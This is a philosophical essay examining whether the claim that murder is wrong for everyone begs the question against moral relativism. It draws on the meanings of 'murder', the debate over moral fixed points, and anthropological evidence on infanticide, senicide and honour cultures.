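# Whether the Appeal to Murder Begs the Question Against Moral Relativism

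## The dispute and its terms

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of some person or group. Its usual opponent, moral objectivism, holds that some moral judgments are true for everyone, whatever any person or society accepts. The ancient Greek sophist Protagoras appears to have held a form of relativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), the view's modern prominence owes much to early twentieth-century anthropologists, especially Franz Boas and his students. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association declared that there is no way to show that the values of one culture are better than those of another.

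Outside philosophy, the dispute often takes the form of a short exchange. An objectivist says that murder is wrong for everyone. A relativist replies that this assumes the point at issue, and adds that people do not even agree on what murder is. Some call an execution murder and others call it justice, and people disagree in the same way about killing in war. The reply combines an objection to the objectivist's argument, that it assumes its conclusion, with an observation that people disagree about killing.

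To find out which side ordinary people take, researchers typically describe two people who disagree about a moral statement and ask whether at most one of them can be correct. Many participants answer as objectivists would, but a significant number do not, and some seem to be objectivists about certain issues and relativists about others. In the studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, participants gave more objectivist answers about robbery than about abortion. The psychologists Goodwin and Darley found that objectivist answers correlate with strong belief and with the impression that most people agree. This fits the exchange rather well, since the objectivist cites murder, where agreement seems almost complete, and the relativist replies with executions and war. The findings do not show who is right, and many of the studies cannot separate relativists from other people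 who reject objectivism.

### What each side holds

Suppose a man poisons his brother to inherit the family farm, and a neighbour says, "This killing was wrong." Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what such a remark means and whether anything makes it true.

A moral objectivist holds that the neighbour's remark is true and that anyone who denies it, in any society, is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes in objectivism the claim that people can sometimes justify their moral beliefs by evidence open to any reasonable and well-informed person.

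Relativists disagree about whose standards count. Agent relativists apply the standards of the person who acts, so they hold that the remark is true if the poisoner's own standards, or those of his society, forbid killing a brother for gain. Appraiser relativists apply the standards of the person who judges, so they hold that the remark is true relative to the neighbour's standards and may be false relative to those of somebody else who hears the story. Appraiser relativism is more common among philosophers.

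Neither kind of relativist thinks that nothing is really wrong, though it is easy to read them that way. Shelly Kagan argues against this reading in the chapter *Relativism*, using a version in which people ought to follow the moral code of their own society. On this view, if the code permits killing in self-defence, it is a fact that a member of the society may do so, and anyone who says otherwise is wrong; if the code forbids it, it is a fact that they may not. Kagan compares this to advice about diet, where there is a right answer for each person even though someone short of calcium should eat dairy products and someone who is lactose intolerant should avoid them. A relativist can therefore consistently condemn the poisoner, while rejecting the further claim that the condemnation holds whatever anybody's standards are.

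Two other positions reject objectivism without being relativist. An error theorist holds that the neighbour's remark tries to state a moral fact, that there are no such facts, and that the remark is therefore false. An expressivist holds that the neighbour is voicing condemnation rather than describing the killing, so the remark is not true or false in the way that "he used arsenic" is. Simon Blackburn and other expressivists present their view as a way to avoid relativism, while critics such as Russ Shafer-Landau argue that it commits them to a form of relativism. Even if the appeal to murder refuted relativism, it would not yet establish objectivism, because error theory or expressivism could still be correct.

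### Disagreement and relativity

The relativist in the exchange moves quickly from the fact that people disagree to the conclusion that moral truth is relative. Philosophers treat these as separate claims. Descriptive moral relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree about morality deeply and widely, and that their disagreements matter more than their agreements. Metaethical moral relativism is the claim that the truth of a moral judgment is relative, so that "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. In this report, "relativism" without qualification means the metaethical claim.

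The descriptive claim does not entail the metaethical one, because when two people disagree, one of them may be wrong. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, gives the example of Jane, who believes that the Earth is more than four thousand years old, and Eric, who denies it. Nobody infers that the age of the Earth varies with the believer. Some disputes that look moral also rest on something else. People may disagree about the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects, and two societies may show respect in different ways while agreeing that one ought to show it. Kagan argues that relativism becomes interesting only if societies differ in their basic principles, since objectivists already accept that different circumstances create different duties.

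So the relativist also needs the premise that many moral disagreements would survive even if both sides had the facts, reasoned well and set their own interests aside. Tersman calls such disagreements radical. One much-discussed piece of evidence for them comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They traced the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults and descends from herding communities, where a reputation for retaliation protected a family's cattle. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that ignorance of the facts does not explain this difference, so it might well persist in ideal conditions. They are right to be tentative, because critics reply that Cohen and Nisbett's evidence does not show what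 their subjects would think after systematic reflection.

Even radical disagreement would not favour relativism over every rival. Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic, observed that what one person thinks is good, another thinks is bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. An error theorist can draw much the same conclusion.

The inference fails in the other direction too. Even if every society accepted the same moral code, a relativist could still say that the code binds people because they accept it, and that it would have been different if they had accepted something else. Near-universal condemnation of murder is evidence against descriptive relativism, but it does not settle whether metaethical relativism is true.

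Relativists must also explain how moral disagreement is possible. On the crudest version of their view, a person who calls meat-eating wrong merely reports disapproving of it, and a person who calls it permissible reports not disapproving. Both reports can be true, so the two people do not contradict each other, which is a strange result for a theory whose main support is moral disagreement. Tersman describes two ways out. The relativist can say that the two people disagree in their attitudes and not in their beliefs, or that they dispute a single proposition whose truth varies with the standards of whoever assesses it. Either reply lets the relativist treat the dispute over executions as a real disagreement, though each needs more theory than the relativist in the exchange has offered.

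### Begging the question

The relativist also answers that the objectivist begs the question. In ordinary speech the phrase often means "raises the question", but in logic it names a fault in an argument, and the fault comes in two forms.

An argument can beg the question by restating its conclusion as a premise. LibreTexts' *Begging the Question* gives the example of someone who is unsure who was President of the United States in 1922 and is told that the President was Warren G. Harding because the President was Warren G. Harding. The premise is true and the conclusion follows, but the listener has no more reason to believe it than before. In practice, the premise and conclusion are usually worded differently, which makes the repetition harder to notice.

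An argument can also beg the question by using a premise that nobody who doubts the conclusion has reason to grant. In *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, Ritola (2009) recalls a familiar example in which a bank manager asks a loan applicant for a reference, and the applicant names Mrs. Smith. The manager does not know her and asks how to tell whether she is trustworthy. The applicant vouches for her. The premise that Mrs. Smith is trustworthy differs from the conclusion that the applicant is, but a manager who doubts the applicant has no reason to accept the premise. The philosopher Frank Jackson had this kind of failure in mind when he wrote that such an argument "could be of no use in convincing doubters".

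An argument can beg the question in either form and still be valid, meaning that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* accordingly classes begging the question as an epistemic fault, one concerning what an argument gives people reason to believe.

A relativist cannot show that the appeal to murder begs the question merely by pointing out that "Murder is wrong for everyone" entails that some moral judgment is true for everyone. The premises of every valid argument entail its conclusion. Ebert, in *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge*, notes that Sextus Empiricus and John Stuart Mill concluded that all valid arguments beg the question. Few philosophers now follow them, since a charge that applies to every valid argument, including every proof in mathematics, gives no reason to distrust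 any one of them.

Showing that an argument's premises entail its conclusion is not enough to show that it begs the question, as an example from Sgaravatti (2013), in *Petitio Principii*, illustrates. Suppose someone argues that if Jane left early, the keys are under the mat; the keys are not under the mat; so Jane did not leave early. The premises entail the conclusion, yet a person can learn about the arrangement with the keys and look under the mat without any opinion about when Jane left. The test is whether someone can have good reason to believe the premises before having good reason to believe the conclusion.

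Sgaravatti turns this into a definition. An argument is circular, relative to the evidence a person has, if that person could not justifiably believe each premise without already justifiably believing the conclusion. His example is the argument that God exists because the Bible says so and everything in the Bible is true. Most people who doubt that God exists have no grounds for believing that everything in the Bible is true, but someone with good independent evidence for that premise could use the argument without circularity. The same argument may therefore beg the question against one listener but not another.

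Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument beg the question. According to Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whose 1999 paper Ritola discusses, an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion or on the reasons for it. John Biro considers the propositions themselves and asks whether anyone could justifiably believe the premise independently of the conclusion. Ritola would keep both accounts because each catches cases that the other misses.

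The two accounts give different tests for the appeal to murder. On Sinnott-Armstrong's account, it matters how the objectivist came to believe that murder is wrong for everyone. The argument is circular if that belief rests on a prior conviction that morality is objective, but it may not be if the belief came from thinking about particular killings. On Biro's account, the question is whether such thinking could ever justify the words "for everyone" or supports only "murder is wrong", which a relativist will accept as true by the relevant standards. The charge has real force here, although some objectivists, following G. E. Moore, reply that the wrongness of certain killings is more credible than any theory that would make it relative.

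### Clear, borderline and contested cases

The objectivist and the relativist also use different kinds of killing as examples, and much of the confusion between them comes from treating these kinds as the same.

A clear case is an act that almost everyone agrees without hesitation is wrong. Poisoning one's brother for his share of the farm is an example.

A borderline case of a vague word is one to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Suppose a man fires a gun into a house at night, thinking it probably empty, and kills someone asleep inside. Nearly everyone would call it murder if he had known the person was there and aimed at the bed, and few would if he had had every reason to think the house was abandoned. Between these cases there is no exact degree of carelessness at which "murder" begins to apply, just as there is no exact number of stones that makes a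 heap. Because the uncertainty is about the word, people may hesitate over whether the shooting was murder and still have no doubt that it was wrong.

A contested case is an act that one side confidently judges wrong and the other confidently judges permissible. The execution of a person guilty of murder is a standard example. Many opponents are sure that it is wrong, many supporters are sure that it is just, and neither group hesitates the way people do over the shot into the house. The two groups may agree about everything the executioner did, and a more precise definition of "murder" would not obviously settle their disagreement.

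The labels "clear" and "contested" describe how people respond to a case. A relativist can therefore accept them without conceding anything about moral truth, and an objectivist cannot treat the label "clear" as proof that a judgment is true for everyone.

Two questions remain to be settled by looking at particular cases. The first is whether a clear case counts against the relativist or whether a relativist can account for it just as well. The second is whether the disputed cases, such as executions and killing in war, make what people say about the clear ones untrue.

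## "Murder is wrong": a sentence that may be true by definition

Objectivists usually begin with the sentence "Murder is wrong" rather than with a particular killing. Almost everyone accepts the sentence, and philosophers use it as a stock example of a moral claim. Elson (2021), for instance, uses it in a review of *Companions in Guilt* as an example of a claim that error theorists reject. The sentence owes some of its certainty to the word "murder", which English speakers use for wrongful killing, unlawful killing and sometimes simply intentional killing. What an objectivist can prove with the sentence depends on which of these the word means.

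### Wrongful killing

Stairs (2013), a philosopher answering a reader who asked why murder is immoral, begins with the quibble that "murder" usually means wrongful killing. If so, "Murder is wrong" amounts to "Wrongful killing is wrong", which is true by definition, like "Bachelors are unmarried", and can be known without learning anything about killing.

If "murder" means wrongful killing, a relativist can accept that murder is wrong. One village's code might let a man kill over an insult to his family, while another's forbids it. Parents in both villages can teach their children that murder is wrong, because the village that permits such killings doesn't count them as murders. In this sense of "murder", the claim that every society forbids murder is also true by definition, so it gives no information about which killings a society forbids.

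Even error theorists can accept it. "All wrongful killings are wrong" does not imply that any killing has been wrongful, just as "All unicorns have horns" does not imply that there are unicorns. Someone who thinks that no act is justified or unjustified can say that killings happen but murders do not. So when error theorists deny that murder is wrong, they must be using "murder" for a kind of killing that actually occurs.

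Adding that murder is wrong whatever anybody thinks does not help, because relativists and their opponents disagree about whether the wrongfulness of a killing depends on human attitudes, and the definition of "murder" cannot settle that. An article in Christianity Today, for example, uses "murder is wrong even if people think it's not" to illustrate the idea that moral truth does not depend on human attitudes.

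Applying the sentence to a case does not help the objectivist either. Suppose someone argues that poisoning your brother for his farm is murder, that murder is wrong, and that the poisoning is therefore wrong. The conclusion follows, but if "murder" means wrongful killing, a person would normally have to judge the poisoning wrong before judging it to be murder. By Sgaravatti's test, that makes the argument circular.

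### Unlawful killing

Lawyers use the word "murder" differently. In section 1111 of Title 18 of the United States Code, Congress defines murder as "the unlawful killing of a human being with malice aforethought". Malice aforethought covers the intention to kill and some other states of mind, such as extreme recklessness. A person who kills unlawfully but without malice commits manslaughter. Jurors can apply these definitions without any theory of ethics.

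If "murder" has its legal meaning, "Murder is wrong" is no longer empty, but objectivists should not want that meaning, because it makes their moral judgments follow the law. If a legislature legalized killing members of a despised minority, those killings would cease to be murders, and an objectivist who said "Murder is wrong" would no longer be condemning them. A prisoner who killed a guard to escape from a death camp, however, might well be a murderer under the law of the state that ran the camp. Many people would also call a judge a murderer for knowingly sending an innocent person to a lawful execution, but in the legal sense they would be mistaken.

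Laws against killing also differ between countries. An objectivist who relied on the legal meaning of "murder" would be defending a standard that varies with what societies enact, which is close to the relativist's view.

### Intentional killing

To make a claim about killing itself, the objectivist needs a description that does not already imply that the act is wrong, such as "intentionally killing a person who has not agreed to it". "Murder is wrong" then means that all such killings are wrong. This is a real claim, since a person can understand it and still deny it. Most people do deny it, because nearly everyone except strict pacifists allows killing in self-defence, and many allow it in war or as a punishment.

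Stairs proposes the weaker claim that killing people is wrong in general, and finds it "as plausible as any moral claim gets to be", partly because rational people would typically much prefer not to be killed. Supporters of assisted suicide can agree, because they are arguing for an exception. So can people who think that abortion is sometimes acceptable, since they usually do not regard a fetus as a person with full rights. The weaker claim has content, and hardly anyone rejects it. But people can agree on it because it leaves open which killings are exceptions, and the relativist in the exchange was asking about those exceptions.

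The objectivist could make the claim universal again by adding "unless the killing is justified", but the sentence is then empty, as before, since it means that killing is wrong except when it isn't. The objectivist could instead list the exceptions, but people will dispute the list. For example, someone who says that capital punishment is murder wants to leave executions off it. Elizabeth Anscombe, like many others, defines murder by reference to killing the innocent, so much of the dispute is then about what "innocent" means.

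So the objectivist faces a dilemma. If "murder" means wrongful killing, "Murder is wrong" is certain, but a relativist need not deny it. If "murder" means a kind of killing described neutrally, the sentence is a substantive claim about how we may act, but people disagree about how far the prohibition extends. The appeal to murder seems so strong partly because it is easy to slide between these meanings and treat the substantive claim as if it were as certain as the definition.

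Translators of the Bible have to make a similar choice. The King James Version of 1611 has "Thou shalt not kill", while many modern translations, including the New International Version, have "You shall not murder". "Kill" makes the prohibition definite but hard to reconcile with the death penalties that Moses later prescribes. "Murder" removes the conflict, but the reader has to find out elsewhere which killings are murders. The Hebrew verb matches neither English word exactly, since it also appears in the laws about people who kill by accident.

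### How both sides can be right

Arguments about murder often get stuck here, with each side thinking the other is denying something obvious. One person says that no one disagrees that unjustified killing is unjustified. Another replies that people disagree widely about which acts are murder.

They are both right, because the remark about unjustified killing is about what a phrase means, and the remark about murder is about which acts the phrase applies to. Similarly, football supporters all agree that a foul is against the rules, but they can still argue about whether a particular tackle was a foul.

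A sensible way to settle a verbal dispute is to give each meaning its own name. Suppose the two people replace "murder" with either "wrongful killing" or "intentional killing". They will then agree that wrongful killing is wrong, and they can ask which intentional killings are wrongful. The objectivist has not yet addressed that question, and the relativist has only pointed out that people answer it differently.

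### Whether "murder" is a thick concept

This remedy assumes that people can separate the description in "murder" from the condemnation, and some philosophers doubt that they always can. Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985 for ethical concepts that describe and evaluate at once. Calling Jane courageous, for example, describes her as willing to face risk and also praises her. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate but describe little.

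The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* includes murder among its standard examples. Someone who claims that O. J. Simpson committed murder seems to be stating a fact that a court could investigate, but also to be judging him in a way that "killed" would not. "Wrongful killing" is only a rough definition, because "murder" describes the act more specifically. A driver who looks at a phone and runs over a cyclist has killed wrongfully, yet few people would call the driver a murderer.

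In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that a description can be enough to make an evaluative word apply. "Rude" is a word of criticism, yet she thought it would be inconsistent to accept that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect and deny that it is rude. An objectivist could similarly argue that anyone who knows all the facts about the poisoning and understands the word "murder" must call the act murder, and in doing so must condemn it. A person could then recognise a murder from the facts, without first deciding that it was wrong, and the argument about the poisoning would no longer be circular.

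R. M. Hare objected that the same reasoning would work for ethnic slurs. If a man was born in Germany, it would follow that the slur for Germans applies to him, and so that one ought to despise him, which is absurd. People who do not share the contempt say "German" instead. In the same way, a person could accept every fact about a killing and decline to use the word "murder". Foot's answer is that avoiding a word does not make it inapplicable, just as someone who hates the word "prune" and always says "dried plum" is still eating prunes.

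Foot's answer seems correct, but it does not give the objectivist enough. A nonbeliever can see that a joke meets a believer's criteria for blasphemy and still find nothing wrong with it, because the nonbeliever rejects the values that come with those criteria. Almost nobody rejects the values that come with "murder," but a relativist can accept this because it is a fact about how widely people agree.

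John McDowell's work on thick concepts raises a further difficulty. He argued that an outsider who did not grasp the evaluative point of a word such as "chaste", even in imagination, could not predict which new cases insiders would apply it to. If the same is true of "murder", no neutral description will pick out all and only murders, and an objectivist who replaces the word with such a description will always change the claim a little. This matters less if the objectivist stops trying to define murder and looks for one narrow kind of killing that everybody condemns.

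### The moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, make the most ambitious attempt to escape the dilemma. They are objectivists who argue that some moral claims, which they call moral fixed points, are true because of the concepts involved and yet are "hardly empty tautologies". Their examples include the claims that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation, to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you, and to satisfy a mild desire if this requires killing many innocent people.

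Cuneo and Shafer-Landau qualify these claims in two ways. They use "wrong" to mean pro tanto wrong, so there is a genuine moral objection to the act, though a weightier consideration might override it. They also limit the claims to beings like us in worlds like ours. They suggest that killing people might not be even pro tanto wrong if the victims came back to life shortly afterward.

The theory rests on Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view that a concept is an abstract way of thinking about things, rather than a word or an idea in somebody's head. Different people can share a concept, and it has a nature of its own. "Recreational slaughter is wrong" is a conceptual truth if it is part of the nature of the concept of wrongness that anything that counts as recreational slaughter must also count as wrong. Such truths need not be obvious. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think it may be a conceptual truth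 that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, which was far from evident before Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau list four signs that a claim is a conceptual truth, and they believe the fixed points show all four. Such a claim is necessarily true if it is true at all. It helps to fix what a subject is about, so people who reject it are no longer discussing that subject. Denying it tends to bewilder those who understand it, and people can know it just by understanding it. To illustrate the bewilderment, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau cite Sharon Street, a critic of moral realism, who writes that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of its captive mother is wrong.

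It follows that people who deny a fixed point have some conceptual deficiency. They may lack the concept of wrongness, grasp it badly, or fail to acknowledge what it plainly implies. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use this to answer the argument from disagreement, since someone with such a deficiency is not a fully competent judge of moral questions. They also reject the assumption, which they attribute to relativists such as Gilbert Harman, that our concepts alone place no limits on what could count as a moral duty.

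Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, think that the theory tacitly assumes that wrongness exists. They draw an analogy with a Christian who believes that God rewards benevolence and that no faith without this belief is a form of Christianity. The Christian may be right about what Christianity is. But it is not a conceptual truth that God exists, and if God does not exist, nobody's benevolence is rewarded by God. The concepts guarantee only that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, they think the concept of wrongness guarantees only that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is wrong. An error theorist can accept that and still think that nothing is wrong.

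Evers and Streumer reply that "Unmarried men are bachelors" needs no such "if" because being a bachelor requires nothing beyond being an unmarried man, whereas an act can be wrong only if wrongness exists. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could deny this and hold that the slaughter only has to take place to be wrong.

Evers and Streumer answer with an imaginary "anti-moralist" whose concept of "wrong-anti" plays the part in this person's life that "wrong" plays in ours. The anti-moralist avoids acts that are wrong-anti, blames people for committing them, and regards it as a conceptual truth that stopping recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. If concepts and ordinary facts are enough to make an act wrong, they seem to be enough to make an act wrong-anti. Each side's judgments are then true by its own concepts, and nothing in the world makes our concepts the correct ones. Evers and Streumer conclude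 that the view would no longer seem to be a form of realism, which a relativist would welcome.

Their objection is strong, and it puts the objectivist back in the position of someone who says that wrongful killing is wrong. In both cases, the claim that everyone must accept is conditional and does not show that any act is wrong for everyone.

Even on the weaker reading, the fixed points would still cause trouble for some relativists. Swinburne (2024) argues in *How to Define 'Moral Realism'* that a system of principles counts as moral only if it includes almost all of certain fixed points. If every moral system must forbid recreational slaughter, no moral code can permit it, and relativists who say that a moral code could contain anything are mistaken. But a society might live by rules that allowed recreational slaughter, even if those rules would not be a morality on this definition. Cuneo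 and Shafer-Landau call such a system "schmorality" and leave aside why anyone should follow morality instead. Until an objectivist answers that question, a relativist can concede that the word "moral" has limits and still hold that a moral code binds only the people who accept it.

Most of the later debate concerns the charge that error theorists are conceptually deficient. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, points out that error theorists and objectivists of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's kind agree about what moral words mean, and disagree about whether there are facts of the kind those words require. Ingram also defends the error theorists' method. They begin with the same moral intuitions as everybody else, look for a theory that vindicates them, try to repair the theory when it fails, and only then conclude that the intuitions were wrong. Philosophers who deny free will or the reality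 of time reason in much the same way, and nobody thinks they misunderstand the word "time".

In *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency* (2017), Kyriacou replies that error theorists do grasp the fixed points intuitively but resist them on reflection, perhaps because of intellectual vices such as a narrow-minded preference for theories that posit as little as possible. Ingram answers in *Are Moral Error Theorists Intellectually Vicious?* (2018) that evidence for this charge is unlikely to be found. Ingram's position seems stronger. To show that error theorists accept bad arguments out of vice, one must first show that the arguments are bad, and the accusation of vice then adds little. Kyriacou returned to the dispute in *Moral Fixed Points, Error Theory and Intellectual Vice* (2023).

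Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau develop a successor to the original proposal in *The Moral Universe* (2024). They still hold that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, but they combine this with a theory of moral facts. They argue that the moral status of certain kinds of act is part of what those acts are, so wrongness belongs to the nature of wanton torture as well as to our way of thinking about it. An objectivist needs a claim of this sort, because it concerns the acts and not only the word "wrong", but a relativist will dispute it.

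## The killing of infants and aged parents: whether all societies forbid murder

An objectivist who makes little progress by appealing to the word "murder" may instead argue from anthropology that people everywhere condemn the same thing. The usual authority is the American anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn, who wrote in 1955 that "every culture has a concept of murder" and that people distinguish it from execution, killing in war and other killings they think justified. Pojman (2001) quotes the sentence in *A Critique of Ethical Relativism* to show that moral codes have more in common than relativists suppose.

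In *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization* (1958), Kluckhohn counted "a concept of unjustifiable killing" among the values found in all cultures, but added that the details of what people prescribe and forbid vary. If he was right, every people condemns some killings and accepts others, but it does not follow that they all condemn the same ones.

Another anthropologist, Rosaldo, in *Of Headhunters and Soldiers*, finds Kluckhohn's universals "surprisingly void of content" and is unsure whether even "Thou shalt not kill" is one. The complaint is fair about how the universals are worded. Whether people also agree in substance depends on which killings they condemn.

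### Infants, parents and strangers

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish philosopher and sociologist, spent much of his career collecting such customs. In *Ethical Relativity* (1932), he reports that every "savage" community, as he called tribal societies, prohibits homicide, and that the moral rules of these communities largely resemble those of "civilized" nations. Objectivists like to cite this finding, but Westermarck was a relativist who thought that moral judgments rest on emotions and that people's emotions differ. Tilley (2000), in *Cultural Relativism*, classes him as a moral subjectivist instead of a cultural relativist, but Westermarck rejected objectivism either way.

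Westermarck also recorded killings that the prohibition did not cover. Many peoples killed or abandoned parents worn out by age or disease. This was especially common among nomadic hunters, whose old people could not keep up on the march, and who in times of hunger preferred to save the young and vigorous. Some peoples continued the custom after becoming prosperous, partly from habit and partly to end lingering suffering, and the old people often approved of it or even insisted on it. Westermarck also mentions an English tradition about the "Holy Mawle", a club that supposedly hung behind the church door for a son to kill his father with when the father reached seventy.

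Infanticide was also widespread. In some tribes parents killed most of their newborns, mainly because food was short or because an infant made it harder for its mother to travel. But poverty does not explain every case. Spartan law required parents to expose deformed infants, meaning to leave them to die, and Aristotle recommended a similar rule. Pagan Romans disapproved of exposing healthy infants but did not think it a very serious offence, and Westermarck says that writers under the Empire discussed it with "frigid indifference". The early Church Fathers held that a parent whose abandoned infant died was guilty of murder. Christians and pagans in the same city therefore both condemned murder but disagreed about whether a parent who abandoned a baby had committed it.

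Westermarck's evidence about strangers helps the relativist even more. He found that in early societies the rule against homicide protected only members of the group, and that people mostly allowed the killing of outsiders and often praised it. Later laws kept traces of this distinction. The Athenians punished the intentional killing of a citizen with death and confiscation of the killer's property, but the intentional killing of a non-citizen only with exile. Among the early Germanic peoples, a stranger from outside the friendly neighbouring tribes had no legal rights and depended on hospitality, which custom limited to three days.

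The evidence about tribal societies is weaker than the rest. Westermarck relied heavily on travellers and missionaries for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that preconceptions often lead observers of other cultures to misread what they see. The objection has less force against the Greek and Roman cases, which historians know from those peoples' own laws and writers.

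### The argument from shared principles

Objectivists reply, with good reason, that peoples who share a moral principle may treat parents and infants differently when their circumstances or factual beliefs differ. The psychologist Karl Duncker defended this reply in 1939, arguing that people judge an act by what it means in their situation, so killing an old man may not be the same kind of act in every society. Solomon Asch, also a psychologist, developed the point in 1952, and James Rachels later made it familiar to students in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*.

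Asch's example is a society whose members kill their parents before they become decrepit, because they believe that people live on after death in the bodily state in which they died. Nineteenth-century visitors to Fiji reported a belief of this kind. A dutiful son in such a society might reason as follows:

1. Children ought to do what is best for their parents.
2. After death, people keep forever the body they died with.
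3. It is better to lose a few years on earth than to be crippled forever.
4. So children ought to see that their parents die while they are still healthy.

Most people elsewhere agree with the son that children ought to do what is best for their parents, and reject only his belief about the afterlife. If that belief were true, a daughter who let her mother grow frail would be condemning her to be frail forever, and her neighbours might well think her selfish.

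The argument is persuasive, but the son's conclusion follows only if he may kill people for their own good, which is a further moral principle. Many Christians have believed that a baptized infant who dies goes straight to heaven, yet no church concluded that parents should kill their children after baptism. The Church also taught that God alone may decide when a life ends, and Westermarck reports that Thomas Aquinas gave this as one of his reasons for condemning suicide. Two peoples could therefore agree about the afterlife and about what they owe their parents, and still disagree about whether to kill them.

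Hardship is a simpler explanation for some of these customs. Rachels describes Inuit families in which a mother nursed each child for years and could carry only one when the family moved. Parents killed a newborn as a last resort, and often looked first for another family to adopt it. Anyone who thinks parents should save the children they can might accept the practice in the same conditions.

Westermarck agreed with the objectivists up to this point, since he too thought that differences due to ignorance, religious belief or harsh conditions are no evidence against objective moral truth. He even denied that human sacrifice was usually wanton cruelty. People who offered a victim to end a plague or a drought believed they were killing one person to save many, and he thought them hardly crueller than a government that sends thousands of men to die in battle.

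The explanation works less well when people disagree about who counts. Pojman describes a Sudanese tribe whose members throw deformed infants into the river because they believe such infants belong to the hippopotamus, their river god. That is a belief about the facts. Pojman also treats the dispute over abortion as a factual disagreement, about whether a fetus is a person, but this is much less plausible. Two people can know exactly how a fetus develops and still disagree about whether it is a person, and no further observation would obviously settle the matter. The Spartans raise the same difficulty, since a Spartan father who exposed a deformed son knew the child was alive, human and his own.

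### Differences that survive agreement on the facts

Westermarck rested much of his case for relativism on the treatment of strangers, because he thought factual error could not explain it. Fear explains some of it, since a stranger might be a raider. But people who praise the killing of a harmless traveller need not believe anything false about him. Westermarck thought their sympathy did not extend to strangers, and that moral rules came to protect outsiders as trade and travel widened people's sympathies.

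Objectivists of Westermarck's time described the same change as a discovery. Some thought people had reasoned their way to it, as the Stoics did when they argued that all human beings share in reason and are therefore fellow citizens of one state. Westermarck answered that reason does not require this step. A judgment is impartial if the person making it would apply the same rule whoever was involved. Someone who thinks it permissible to cheat or kill foreigners, and grants foreigners the same permission in return, meets that condition.

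The philosopher Henry Sidgwick once told Westermarck that moral disagreement would disappear if everyone had sufficient insight into the facts and a "sufficiently developed" moral consciousness. Westermarck replied that "sufficiently developed" means, in practice, agreeing with the speaker, so the phrase presupposes the universal agreement that it appears to prove. Westermarck was right that this begs the question. A relativist has no reason to grant that moral development leads everyone to the same answers unless the objectivist can say what development consists of without mentioning those answers.

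Later philosophers looked for such disagreements through closer observation. Richard Brandt studied the Hopi of Arizona and published the results in 1954. He learned that Hopi children would tie a bird to a string and play with it so roughly that they broke its legs or wings, and that adults seldom objected. He looked for a factual belief that might explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, and found none. Tersman reports Brandt's conclusion that the Hopi and white Americans differed in their basic moral attitudes, and notes that Michele Moody-Adams has criticised it. It is hard for an outsider to be sure they have found every belief that bears on a custom. The case also concerns birds, so it provides little evidence about attitudes to murder.

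The evidence about the culture of honour in the American South comes closer, because some of it concerns killing. Cohen and Nisbett wrote to hundreds of employers in the name of a 27-year-old job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version of the letter, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen cars because his family needed money. In the 112 replies that Cohen and Nisbett assessed, Southern employers were more sympathetic than Northern ones to the applicant who had killed, but the two regions did not differ in their replies to the thief.

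In a laboratory experiment, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues had an assistant bump into some white male students in a corridor and insult them. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 per cent in Southerners who were insulted and 42 per cent in Southerners who were not. Among Northerners, the rises were 33 per cent in those who were insulted and 39 per cent in those who were not.

Doris and Plakias rely on these findings, which are suggestive. But an employer can sympathise with a man convicted of manslaughter and still think he did wrong, and cortisol measures stress, not moral opinion. At most, the letters show that Southerners find such a killing easier to excuse. In *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, Demetriou rejects Cohen and Nisbett's explanation and describes honour as a system of rules for competing over prestige. On this account, honour differs more deeply from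 liberal morality than they supposed. Demetriou takes its lasting appeal to show that more than one set of moral principles may be sound, which an objectivist can accept.

Two more recent studies, both of which Tersman cites, compared judgments about harm directly. Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) put moral dilemmas about harm to rural Maya villagers in Mexico. Like people in industrialised countries, the villagers thought it worse to harm someone as a means to a greater good than as a side effect, but they did not share the view that harming by acting is worse than harming by failing to act. Barrett and colleagues (2016) described wrongs such as striking a person and poisoning a water supply to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale. People in all ten took intentions into account to some degree, but intentions mattered a great deal in Los Angeles and very little on the Fijian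 island of Yasawa.

Objectivists can point out that neither study found a people who thought it acceptable to injure their neighbours. Relativists can answer that the participants disagreed about whether an accident excuses a harm and whether letting someone die is as bad as killing. People's answers to those questions help determine which killings they count as murder.

### Whether any rule could be a moral rule

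Foot also gave a reason that does not depend on fieldwork to expect some agreement. She denied that just any rule could be a moral one, and imagined someone whose basic principle was that nobody should look at hedgehogs by moonlight. She argued that we could not understand this as a moral principle unless the person also believed that looking at them did some harm, or supplied some other background. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents her argument as an objection to descriptive relativism, because if moral concepts have their own content, that content limits how far moral codes can differ. Applied to killing, the argument suggests that a people who did not care at all whether they killed one another would have no morality, rather than a strange one.

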